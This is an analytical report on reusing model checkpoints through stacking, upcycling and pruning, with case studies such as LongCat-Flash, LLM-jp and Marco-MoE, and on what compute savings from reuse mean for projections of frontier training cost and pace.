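According to the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), the Meituan LongCat Team first trained a 14-layer model from random weights on tens of billions of tokens, then stacked two copies of it to make the 28-layer LongCat-Flash. The main stage of training covered about 20 trillion tokens.

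The larger model continued the smaller model's learning-rate schedule and count of training examples from where they had stopped. This avoided the increase in learning rate that may have slowed Liew and Kato's stacked models.

The shallow stage itself saved only about 0.12% of the main stage's compute, assuming "tens of billions" means 50 billion tokens. Those tokens made up 0.25% of the main stage, and each took about half the usual compute. Any larger benefit has to come from faster learning.

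Meituan's team tested this on a smaller MoE with 6 billion active parameters. The loss rose just after stacking, then fell faster than in a randomly initialised model and ended lower. The team reports the same pattern consistently across its experiments but doesn't convert the difference in loss into tokens or compute. LongCat-Flash activates about 27 billion parameters per token on average, more than four times as many as the test model, and Meituan didn't train a randomly initialised version for comparison. Meituan evidently found the smaller experiments convincing, but they don't show how much compute stacking saved after 20 trillion tokens, or whether it still saved any.

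Meituan's LongCat-Flash team also warns that training the small model for too long may make the large one learn less from each token. This agrees with the interaction term in Liew and Kato's scaling law, though Meituan gives no figures for checking the law's constants. The LongCat-Flash precursor had about 13.5 billion active parameters and was trained on only 50 billion tokens, or roughly four tokens per active parameter. The 0.5-billion-parameter sources in Liew and Kato's long stacking experiment had seen between 18 and 148 tokens per parameter. The from-scratch model's early win in that experiment is therefore a poor guide to what happened in LongCat-Flash.

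Meituan's developers offer two conjectures about why stacking helps. Small models converge quickly, so they may provide better starting weights than random initialisation. Stacking may also act as regularisation that keeps the parameters from collapsing into a less useful arrangement. They report no experiment that distinguishes between these explanations.

### A bet on stopping early

Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI company, used smaller models to initialise larger ones in its PLaMo 2 series. Most of the models' early training used a hybrid design instead of a standard transformer, combining attention to nearby tokens with Mamba layers, which carry information forward in a fixed-size memory. The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) compares two 8-billion-parameter models, one with random initial weights and one with reused weights. The reused model learned much faster at first and still had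 the lower training loss at the end of the comparison. It also did better on several downstream tasks.

The company's researchers write that the benefits of checkpoint reuse typically shrink or turn negative as training continues, but they argue that long training runs take so much compute that reuse will usually help more than it hurts. In effect, they assume that most runs end before a model trained from scratch catches up.

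Ai2's choice to train from scratch is consistent with this bet, because Ai2 plans much longer runs. Neither developer measured the break-even point for the model it was about to train.

Preferred Networks also reused a larger model's weights to make a smaller one. It made PLaMo 2.1 8B by pruning its 31-billion-parameter model (removing the less important weights) and then training the smaller model to imitate the larger one. PLaMo 2.1 8B scored 63.5% on MMLU, compared with 57.3% for an 8B model made without pruning or imitation, but it scored only 37.2% on a Japanese coding test, where the other model scored 46.3%. A large checkpoint can therefore be useful for making smaller models as well as larger ones.

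### Upcycled models from Japan

In November 2024, SB Intuitions (2024), a subsidiary of SoftBank, released Sarashina2-8x70B, an early attempt at upcycling on a very large scale. The company had copied the feed-forward blocks of its dense 70-billion-parameter model into eight experts per layer. Eight full copies of the model would have 560 billion parameters, but the experts share the same attention blocks, so the total is lower. It is 400 billion according to the press release and over 450 billion according to the model card, SB Intuitions' *Sarashina2-8x70B*.

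The company described upcycling as an efficient way to build the model and reported the highest scores on several Japanese benchmarks, which it ran itself. It promised details later but gave no training cost or token count, so readers can't calculate the saving. The model card does show one drawback of the method: the model needs 16 Nvidia H100 GPUs to run at standard precision.

LLM-jp, a project led by Japan's National Institute of Informatics, provides much better evidence. It made two MoEs from dense models with 1.8 billion and 13 billion parameters using Drop-Upcycling, which randomly reinitializes part of each copied expert. In a May talk, *Scaling Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Nakamura (2026) reported that the smaller MoE had lower loss and better benchmark results than a from-scratch version over up to about 2.1 trillion tokens of training. Nakamura is also the lead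 author of *Drop-Upcycling*, whose comparisons with from-scratch models stopped at 500 billion tokens.

The lead therefore lasted at least four times as long as the earlier experiments could show, and about four times as long as the lead of OLMoE's upcycled model. If the 1.8-billion-parameter source was trained on about 2.1 trillion tokens, as LLM-jp's 3.7-billion-parameter dense model was, the catch-up share is above 100%. The partly random experts could explain why this model did so much better than OLMoE's plain copies, but so could different data and learning rates. The slides also don't describe how the from-scratch model was tuned.

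This is still an equal-token comparison. On the same assumption about source tokens, the compute used to train the source model could have trained the MoE, which has 2.9 billion active parameters, on another 1.3 trillion tokens. With all of the compute, a from-scratch MoE could have trained on about 3.4 trillion tokens, and LLM-jp's result doesn't show whether it would then outperform the one started from the checkpoint.

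The larger LLM-jp model has 73 billion total parameters and 22 billion active ones. Nakamura reports that it matches or outperforms the project's dense 172-billion-parameter model on a Japanese benchmark suite. The MoE model uses about an eighth as many parameters per token, but this comparison does not separate the effect of the copied weights from the general advantage of MoEs over dense models.

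Comparing two models by loss can also be misleading when they differ in sparsity. In a separate project, Nakamura and his colleagues trained MoEs with between 8 and 256 experts per layer on 125 billion tokens. Loss kept falling as they added parameters, but performance on mathematical reasoning improved and then got worse. Among models with the same loss, the sparser ones did worse on reasoning tasks. If a scaling law forecasts lower loss from upcycling to a very sparse model, the gain on reasoning tasks may therefore be smaller than the forecast suggests.

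### How Marco-MoE counts its compute

Marco-MoE is a family of multilingual models from Alibaba's international commerce division. Both of its base models started from Qwen3-0.6B, a small dense model from Alibaba's Qwen team. For the larger one, Marco-Mini, the developers cut each feed-forward block into quarters, used the pieces to fill 256 narrow experts per layer, and redrew part of the experts' weights at random. Eight experts per layer are active for each token, so the model uses 0.86 billion of its 17.3 billion parameters per token. The developers trained it on 5.1 trillion tokens covering 29 languages, using at most a few hundred GPUs.

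*Marco-MoE* lists 1.56 × 10²³ FLOP as the training compute. By the 6 × N × D estimate, the 5.1 trillion tokens account for only 0.26 × 10²³. The remaining 83% matches the compute needed to train a 0.6-billion-parameter source model on 36 trillion tokens, so the developers seem to have counted the source model in full, which is unusual for a model built on a public checkpoint.

| Base model | Training compute, 10²³ FLOP | English average | General multilingual average |
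|---|---|---|---|
| Marco-Mini, continuation only | 0.26 | 63.7 | 50.9 |
| Marco-Mini, with its source | 1.56 | 63.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.96 | 57.2 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 8.64 | 63.3 | 48.3 |

Marco-Mini used about a quarter of the compute of Google's Gemma 3 4B if the compute used to train its source checkpoint is not counted, and 1.6 times Gemma's compute if it is. It used 3% of Qwen3 4B's compute without the source's training and 18% with it, and its average scores were slightly higher. Qwen3 4B scored slightly higher on a third set of tests, which covered regional and cultural knowledge.

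None of these ratios measures the compute saved by reuse, because the dense models differ from Marco-Mini in architecture and training data. Marco-Mini's data included a large amount of synthetic text aimed at the skills and languages in the tests. The developers' only run from random weights was about 2% as long as the final run.

The decision to upcycle is still easy to defend. The continuation used about a fifth as much compute as training the source model, and upcycling is the better choice in such cases under Skywork's rule of thumb. It also ran for 5.1 trillion tokens, only 14% as many as the source was trained on, although this is ten times as many as OLMoE's upcycled model trained on before losing its lead.

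### A full-size comparison outside language

ByteDance tested upcycling on the architecture of a model it later deployed. The Mamoda Team's *Mamoda2.5* (2026) describes a system that generates and edits images and video. Its main component is an MoE with 25 billion total and 3 billion active parameters, made from Wan2.2, a dense video model with 5 billion parameters.

Each layer has 128 routed experts, each much narrower than the dense block. To fill an expert, the developers randomly picked 1,024 of the block's 14,336 inner values and copied the weights attached to them. Two experts share only about 73 of these values on average, so the experts differ from the start even though none of their weights were redrawn at random.

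They trained four versions for the same number of steps. GenEval measures how well generated images follow written instructions.

| Starting weights | GenEval |
|---|---|
| All random | 70.79 |
| Attention copied, experts random | 81.81 |
| Attention and experts copied | 83.26 |
| Attention and experts copied, half of each expert redrawn | 82.66 |

The version with copied attention and experts took about 8,000 steps to reach a training loss that the randomly initialized version reached after about 40,000, a marginal saving of 80%. Copying only the attention blocks produced 88% of the gain on GenEval, in line with the *Drop-Upcycling* runs that fully reinitialized every expert.

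Redrawing half of each expert made the Mamoda model learn more slowly. The Mamoda team argues that because each expert inherits only 7% of the dense block, random selection already makes the experts varied enough, and redrawing mostly destroys useful weights. Redrawing may do less harm in Marco-Mini, where each expert holds a quarter of its source block, but its developers don't report results for a version without redrawing.

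Copied weights help most early in training, so a fivefold speed-up after 40,000 steps doesn't imply a fivefold saving over a full run. The result also concerns images, for which there is no scaling law for checkpoint reuse to test it against.

### What developers leave out

The table lists the MoEs by size, with the closest from-scratch comparison that their developers describe.

| Model | Total parameters | From-scratch comparison |
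|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash | 560 billion | Smaller model with 6 billion active parameters |
| Sarashina2-8x70B | Over 450 billion | None in the announcement |
| LLM-jp 8×13B | 73 billion | None in the talk, which uses a dense model instead |
| Mamoda2.5 | 25 billion | Same size, about 40,000 steps |
| Marco-Mini | 17.3 billion | Same size, 100 billion of 5.1 trillion tokens |
| LLM-jp 8×1.8B | 9.2 billion | Same size, up to about 2.1 trillion tokens |

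The comparisons get weaker as the models get larger, because a second run costs as much as the first. Only the smallest model was compared with a model of the same size trained from scratch for trillions of tokens. For the largest models, where a saving would be worth the most money, the only evidence is pilot runs and the fact that the developers acted on them.

Selective reporting makes these pilots look better than they should. Suppose reuse had no effect on average, but results varied between developers because of their data, settings and luck. Developers with good results would adopt reuse and describe their pilots in their technical reports. The others would start from random weights and have little reason to mention the test. The published reports would then contain almost nothing but successes. Ai2 and Kunlun did publish experiments in which the from-scratch model won, but their reports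 don't show how many other developers tried reuse and dropped it.

Counting announcements wouldn't give a reliable adoption rate, because developers who reuse a checkpoint don't always say so when they announce the model. In *Release of LLM-jp-3 MoE Series*, the National Institute of Informatics listed the parameter counts, data and results for LLM-jp's two MoEs, but didn't mention that they were upcycled and left the training methods to a separate blog post.

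Outsiders know even less about closed models. *Drop-Upcycling* cites unofficial reports even for the claim that OpenAI's GPT-4 is an MoE, which is a much more basic fact than where a model's initial weights came from. Large American companies have described some reuse in smaller models. Preferred Networks traces its method to a 2023 presentation on Microsoft's Phi-2, and notes that Meta used pruning to make a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. These examples show that the companies know the techniques, but not whether they use them to start their largest training runs.

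## What reuse does to projections of training cost and pace

Outsiders don't know how often the leading companies reuse checkpoints, but they can calculate how much compute this could save. Suppose every new frontier model started from the one before it and recovered all the compute spent on that earlier model. At the current growth rate, each new run would take about 20% less compute. Projected costs would drop once by the same fraction, then rise as fast as before.

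### Current trends in compute and cost

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a 2026 dashboard from a non-profit research institute, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of five each year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. At that rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months. Frontier models here are those that were among the top five by training compute at release.

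Training cost has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year, more slowly than training compute, which has grown by a factor of 5, because computing has become cheaper. The dashboard shows AI chips delivering 49% more performance per dollar each year since 2023, and dividing 5 by 1.49 gives about 3.4.

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives an earlier, lower estimate: costs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016 to the end of 2023, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. The estimate covers 41 models, each among the ten that had used the most compute when it came out. Each model's cost is the estimated value that its chips, servers and networking lost during the final training run, plus the electricity. Using cloud rental prices instead gave nearly the same growth rate, but costs about twice as high.

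GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost an estimated $40 million to train. If costs grew 2.4 times a year from there, a run at the start of 2027 would cost about $1 billion. The ends of the interval for that growth rate would give about $0.6 billion and $2.3 billion, and the dashboard's rate of 3.5 times a year would give about $4.7 billion. The choice of growth rate therefore affects a cost projection far more than a 20% saving from reuse.

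### How efficiency enters a projection

A projection of AI capabilities also has to allow for better training methods. Forecasters usually do this with the formula

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Effective compute is the amount of compute a developer using older methods would have needed for the same result. If physical compute grows fivefold a year and better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance to a third each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. A 20% saving from reuse is a one-time gain that multiplies efficiency by 1.25.

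Estimates of efficiency growth disagree widely. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, Epoch AI has estimated that the training compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) instead measured the price of running models, and found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by five to ten times a year. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues then looked only at open models, whose prices should be closer to the cost of running them, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. This left a similar gain of about three times a year, which is useful for projecting what AI will cost to use but doesn't measure training efficiency.

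Benchmark-based estimates for training are higher and less precise. One central estimate is about 6× a year, with a range from 1× to 50×. Estimates of catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to match an existing model, are higher still, at 16× to 60× a year for models released between 2023 and 2025, depending on how the analyst averages across capability levels. Developers catching up can train on a leading model's outputs and already know that its performance is achievable, so this rate is weak evidence of how fast the frontier moves.

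The forum post's author is sceptical of all the fast rates for training. Apart from the switch to transformers and the 2022 correction to how developers balance model size against data, he credits improvements in the core learning algorithm with less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. He tests this view on nanochat, a small language model that costs $73 to train and matches GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 in 2019. He tentatively attributes the roughly 600-fold difference to cheaper hardware (a factor of 6), learning algorithms (5), software tuned to the hardware (2.5) and better data (8), and doesn't include reused weights.

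He also warns about double counting. If a company buys a chip that handles lower-precision numbers and then adapts its training method to use them, an analyst might count the gain twice, once as better hardware and once as better algorithms. Reuse creates a similar risk, because the published trends may already include some of its savings.

### Whether the trends already include reuse

How reuse affects projections of training compute depends on whether a database counts the compute used to train the source model. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for its database of AI models, defines a model's training compute as the total "including pretrained base models used as components". The page doesn't mention upcycling or model growth, but both seem to fall under this rule. If so, the database would count both the source model's training and the later training, and reuse would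 improve measured efficiency only when that total was less than the compute needed to train a comparable model from scratch.

The rule can greatly change a model's apparent efficiency. For example, counting the source makes Marco-Mini's training compute six times as large, which is equivalent to about 20 months of progress if efficiency improves threefold each year. In distillation, where a model learns from another model's outputs, the rule probably doesn't count the teacher's training compute, because the teacher isn't a component of the finished model. Catch-up estimates that use this database may therefore include most of the gains from distillation but only part of those from copied weights.

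According to Epoch AI's *Records*, the database names a base model for 709 of its 3,731 entries. A blank can mean that the developer started from random weights or didn't say what it started from. Unlike the database's compute figures, its training times leave out the time spent on a previously published base model. Dividing compute by time would therefore make a model built on one look as if it had trained unusually fast.

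The cost data may account for reuse in yet another way. Cottier and colleagues excluded fine-tuned versions of models already on their list, and they calculated costs from the chip-hours of the final run. If a developer upcycled a frontier model and reported only the chip-hours used after copying, their method would give only the marginal cost, while the compute record would also include the original checkpoint's training. And if leading companies were already reusing checkpoints during the years a cost trend covers, the trend already includes some of the saving, so a forecaster who subtracted another 20% would count that part twice.

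The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) conclude that this total would probably include the compute used to train the source model as well as the compute used to grow it. They argue that a developer could still use growth to match the capabilities of a 10²⁵ FLOP model while keeping total compute below the limit. To close this loophole, they propose a threshold of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for grown models.

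### Reusing the last generation

Suppose the last generation's model took C units of compute, and its successor would take g × C from scratch. If reuse has a replacement ratio of c, each unit spent on the old model avoids c units of from-scratch compute. The developer therefore avoids c × C, and the saving as a share of the new run is

saving = (c × C) / (g × C) = c/g

If the old model took 10²⁶ FLOP and g is 5, the new one would take 5 × 10²⁶ from scratch. With c at 1, reuse cuts this to 4 × 10²⁶, a 20% saving. With c at 0.5, the new run takes 4.5 × 10²⁶, a 10% saving.

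The growth factor g applies to a generation, which needn't last a year. The table assumes that compute keeps growing five times a year.

| Time between generations | g | Saving if c = 1 | Saving if c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.2 | 45% | 22% |
| 1 year | 5 | 20% | 10% |
| 2 years | 25 | 4% | 2% |

The formula describes the average step along the trend and can't predict the saving for a particular release, because real generations are less regular. GPT-5, for example, used less training compute than GPT-4.5. An analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* attributes this to OpenAI's focus on post-training a smaller model. In post-training, developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it to follow instructions and solve problems.

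Epoch AI's *The limited benefit of recycling foundation models* (2023) contains a similar calculation. It models a developer that trains one model a year and reuses the previous one each time:

Aₙ = Cₙ + α × Aₙ₋₁

Cₙ is the compute actually used in year n, and Aₙ is the adjusted compute, which a from-scratch run would need to reach the same performance. The parameter α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the old model's value that survives reuse. If Cₙ grows by a factor of r each year, the ratio Aₙ/Cₙ settles at 1/(1 − α/r), which is highest when α = 1. Epoch AI used a growth rate of 4.2 and found a maximum ratio of 1.3, a compute saving of 24% (1/4.2). At today's growth rate of 5, the maximum ratio is 1.25 and the saving is 20%. Epoch AI assumed values for α and didn't measure it.

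The two formulas differ slightly once the source is itself a reused model. Suppose the first model takes 1 unit of compute, the second would take 5 from scratch but takes 4 with reuse, and the third would take 25 from scratch. If the second model is worth the full 5 units, the third takes 20 and the saving is again 20%. If only the 4 units spent on the second model count towards c, the third takes 21 and the saving is 16%. Over many generations, the saving under this stricter count approaches one sixth.

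Better algorithms reduce the saving much more. If new methods could reproduce last year's model with a third of its original compute, copying its weights would save at most that third, which is one fifteenth, or about 7%, of the new run's compute. Copied weights can also tie the new model to an old architecture that learns less efficiently. Epoch AI represents this by giving the reused model only a fraction β of the compute-equivalent that new algorithms would provide in a fresh start. With effective compute growing 15 times a year, reuse is worthwhile only if β is above about 0.93, meaning that keeping the old design loses less than about 7% of the new run's effective compute.

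Reuse would save a larger share of training compute if that compute grew more slowly from one model to the next. Suppose companies stopped increasing their training budgets and relied on chips that gave 49% more performance per dollar each year. Each model would then use only 1.49 times as much compute as the last, and a replacement ratio of 1 would save 67% of the new model's training compute. Reuse could therefore partly offset a slowdown in investment, although it adds little while budgets are growing quickly.

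### The likely replacement ratio

For a finished dense model, a replacement ratio of 1 looks optimistic. At g = 5, the new run takes at least four times as much compute as the source did. The break-even points measured in the upcycling experiments came much earlier, at about twice the source's compute or less. Beyond the break-even point, reuse increases the compute needed, so the replacement ratio is negative.

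The ratio can be small even before that point. In the T5 experiment, when the upcycled model had trained for 61% of the source model's training time, reusing the source had replaced only about 12% of that time.

Dwivedi and colleagues' expert-doubling experiment gave a much more favourable result. After continued training on as many tokens as the source had used, the expanded model slightly beat a from-scratch model trained on the same total number of tokens. The expansion barely changed the FLOP per token, so the source's compute replaced an equal amount of later compute and c was about 1. In GPU-hours, c was nearly 2 because the smaller source ran faster per token. But the from-scratch run needed only twice the source's FLOP, while a typical yearly step at the frontier takes five times as much. The source and continuation data were also similar, which may not be true for a company that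 has spent a year improving its data.

A forecaster might therefore assume that reusing the last generation saves 20% of training compute in an optimistic case and nothing in a realistic one. Reinitializing part of the experts' weights may justify a figure in between, although LLM-jp's long comparison also stopped well short of five times the source model's compute.

### A lower line with the same slope

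If reuse saves the same fraction s of every run, the projected cost in year t is

cost = (1 − s) × C₀ × 3.5ᵗ

where C₀ is the cost of a from-scratch run at the start. The factor 1 − s lowers the whole line, but cost still grows 3.5 times a year. From-scratch runs costing $1 billion, $3.5 billion and $12.3 billion in successive years would cost $0.8 billion, $2.8 billion and $9.8 billion with a 20% saving.

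A forecaster can mistake a one-year drop in cost growth for a lasting slowdown. If a company trains a model from scratch for $1 billion and then starts reusing checkpoints, its run the next year costs $2.8 billion instead of $3.5 billion. Growth seems to have slowed from 3.5 times a year to 2.8, but it returns to 3.5 the year after.

A one-off saving is easier to judge as a length of time. With a 20% saving, a developer can afford a given model once its compute reaches 80% of the from-scratch requirement. At five times a year, compute takes 1.7 months to grow from 80% to 100%, so the model can arrive that much earlier. In general, the time gained in months is

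12 × ln(1/(1 − s)) / ln(yearly growth)

| Saving | Compute growing 5× a year | Cost growing 3.5× a year | Effective compute growing 15× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 months | 1.0 months | 0.5 months |
| 20% | 1.7 months | 2.1 months | 1.0 months |
| 35% | 3.2 months | 4.1 months | 1.9 months |
| 50% | 5.2 months | 6.6 months | 3.1 months |

The first column of times applies to a run of fixed size. The cost column shows how long reuse would delay the point at which spending reaches a given level, such as $10 billion. The last column suits a forecast of when models will reach a given capability, because it accounts for better algorithms, which would soon have closed part of the gap without reuse. Even a 50% saving, far more than c/g gives at current growth rates, would bring that date forward by only about three months.

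### Savings that change with scale

Reuse changes the growth rate only if the percentage saving keeps changing. To slow compute growth from fivefold a year to fourfold, reuse would have to cut the remaining requirement by another fifth every year. The saving would be 20% in the first year, 36% in the second and 67% in the fifth. With g at 5, a 67% saving requires a replacement ratio of about 3.4. The experiments with finished models provide no evidence of a ratio that high.

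The interaction term makes a steadily growing saving even less likely. Each generation tends to train on more tokens than the last, and the more a source has been trained, the more slowly its successor learns. Liew and colleagues' published constants give a rough replacement ratio of 0.22 for a 1-billion-parameter source trained on 2 trillion tokens and upcycled for 500 billion more. With 10 trillion source tokens, the ratio falls to 0.13. The interaction causes this fall, since the ratio would rise to 0.28 if the exponent on continuation tokens stayed at its value for the 2-trillion-token source.

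These ratios are probably too high, because the same constants predict a saving for OLMoE at a point where the experiment found none. They also apply to continuations much shorter than a frontier company would plan. But the fall from 0.22 to 0.13 suggests that a developer who trains each source for longer shouldn't expect a growing return from reusing it.

If the compute saving from reuse shrank with scale, training costs would rise faster than the underlying trend. Suppose reuse saves 20% at one scale and only 10% once from-scratch training takes ten times as much compute. At growth of five times a year, from-scratch compute rises tenfold in about 17 months. Over those months, the compute needed with reuse would grow by about 5.4 times a year. Growth would return to five times a year once the saving stopped shrinking.

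*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a second 2025 paper by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that two past improvements, by contrast, became more valuable with scale. These were the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network for text, to transformers, and the 2022 correction to the balance of model size and data. The forum post gives a hypothetical example in which the advantage of transformers over LSTMs is ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018. Researchers who measured efficiency over those seven years would then record an extra tenfold gain, or nearly 40% a year, even if nobody had changed the algorithm after 2018.

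If the savings from reuse rose with model size, reuse could similarly look like continuing progress. The experiments don't test this near frontier scale. Epoch AI identifies Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is thousands of times more compute than even the upcycling runs for the 15-billion-parameter Nemotron model used.

### Purpose-made precursors

A small precursor trained only to start a larger model isn't subject to the c/g calculation, because its size has nothing to do with the last generation. If the precursor takes a share p of the compute that the full run would need from scratch, the full-path saving is

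saving = p × (c − 1)

In Du and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter experiment, p was 0.83% and c was about 43, which gives the reported 35%.

Pistillo and Villalobos collect savings of 20% to 76% from studies of model growth. The 76% comes from an image model, and the same method saved 39% on a version of BERT and 60% on a version of GPT. They also plot a case in which the grown model needed about half the usual compute and the small model took 1% of the total. Their range isn't a good guide to frontier runs because it mixes different methods and ways of counting, and is affected by the problems with learning-rate schedules that Kaddour and colleagues found in this literature.

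If a 35% saving held at frontier scale, it would save more than reusing the last generation. A $1 billion run would cost $650 million, and a run of a given size could happen 3.2 months earlier. But the effect on the growth rate would be the same as before, because each generation would use a new precursor and save a similar fraction. The two savings also can't simply be added, since a model has only one set of starting weights.

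The saving may also shrink over a long training run, as it did in Du and colleagues' test of a 410-million-parameter model. That test was extremely long for such a small model, so a frontier model might lose the saving more slowly.

### How much of the budget a saving affects

Companies use compute for experiments, failed runs and evaluation as well as for the final training run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of the final run alone. A 20% saving on the final run would therefore reduce total development compute by 5% to 17%.

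Staff costs reduce the percentage saving further. For GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, Cottier and colleagues attribute 29% to 49% of the total development cost to research staff, including equity. Hardware and energy make up the rest. Combining these ranges, a 20% saving on the final run reduces the total cost by roughly 2% to 12%. All four models date from 2023 or earlier, so the proportions may have changed.

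Saving compute doesn't always save money. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, 20 times the amount they attribute to the run itself. If a company has already bought its chips, a shorter run frees them for other work but doesn't reduce what the company spent on them.

The trend towards longer training runs could also cancel the saving. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the length of frontier runs has grown by a factor of 1.4 each year, which is one reason training costs have risen faster than the price of the leading supercomputers. If reuse shortened every run by 20%, this trend would return them to their old length in about eight months.

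### Savings spent on larger runs

Companies may use the saving to train a better model. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate two effects of cheaper training: an access effect, which lets more developers reach a given level of performance, and a performance effect, which lets each developer get a better model for the same money. Companies at the frontier benefit mainly from the performance effect, because they can use the extra efficiency to train more capable models than anyone has before.

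If a company keeps its budget fixed and reuse saves 20% of the compute, it can train the equivalent of a from-scratch run with 25% more compute. Pistillo and Villalobos calculate from the Chinchilla results that 14.4% more compute lowers loss by 2%, and the same curve gives a reduction of about 3.3% for 25% more. Reuse would then make the model slightly better without changing projected spending.

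Chips have become cheaper per operation and algorithms have improved, yet the cost of frontier training has still grown 3.5-fold a year. This doesn't prove that efficiency caused the extra spending, since companies might have raised their budgets anyway. Pilz and colleagues offer a conceptual model but don't estimate what share of a saving goes into larger runs. A cost projection could reasonably include one case in which companies keep the whole saving and another in which they spend all of it on training.

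### Followers with open checkpoints

Reuse can save a much larger share of compute for a follower, meaning a developer with a small budget and access to someone else's model. The c/g formula still applies, but g is now the compute the follower would need to train from scratch divided by the compute used to train the borrowed model. If the follower's model would take 10²³ FLOP from scratch and the borrowed checkpoint took 10²⁴, g is 0.1, and a replacement ratio (c) of only 0.05 would halve the follower's compute. The same ratio would save the original developer 1% on a next-generation model with a g of 5.

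The follower's run is also short compared with the source's, as Marco-Mini's was, so it is more likely to end before a from-scratch model would catch up. Pilz and colleagues point out that releasing a model's parameters lets others overcome the investment barrier, citing Meta's Llama 2 as an example. A follower can then spend far less than the full-path figure that Epoch AI's database would record.

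Reuse could speed up the spread of existing capabilities without advancing the frontier. If the compute needed to match an existing model already falls by a factor of 16 each year, halving it through reuse lets a follower catch up three months sooner. If it falls by a factor of three, the same halving lets a follower catch up nearly eight months sooner. But some of today's catch-up rate may already come from followers who copy weights, so adding the full saving could count it twice.

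Open checkpoints are less helpful to followers who want to surpass the source model. As their planned run gets longer, g rises, the saving shrinks and the break-even point gets closer. A follower with enough compute to compete at the frontier therefore faces much the same choice as the leading companies, except that it can reuse only the models that others have released.
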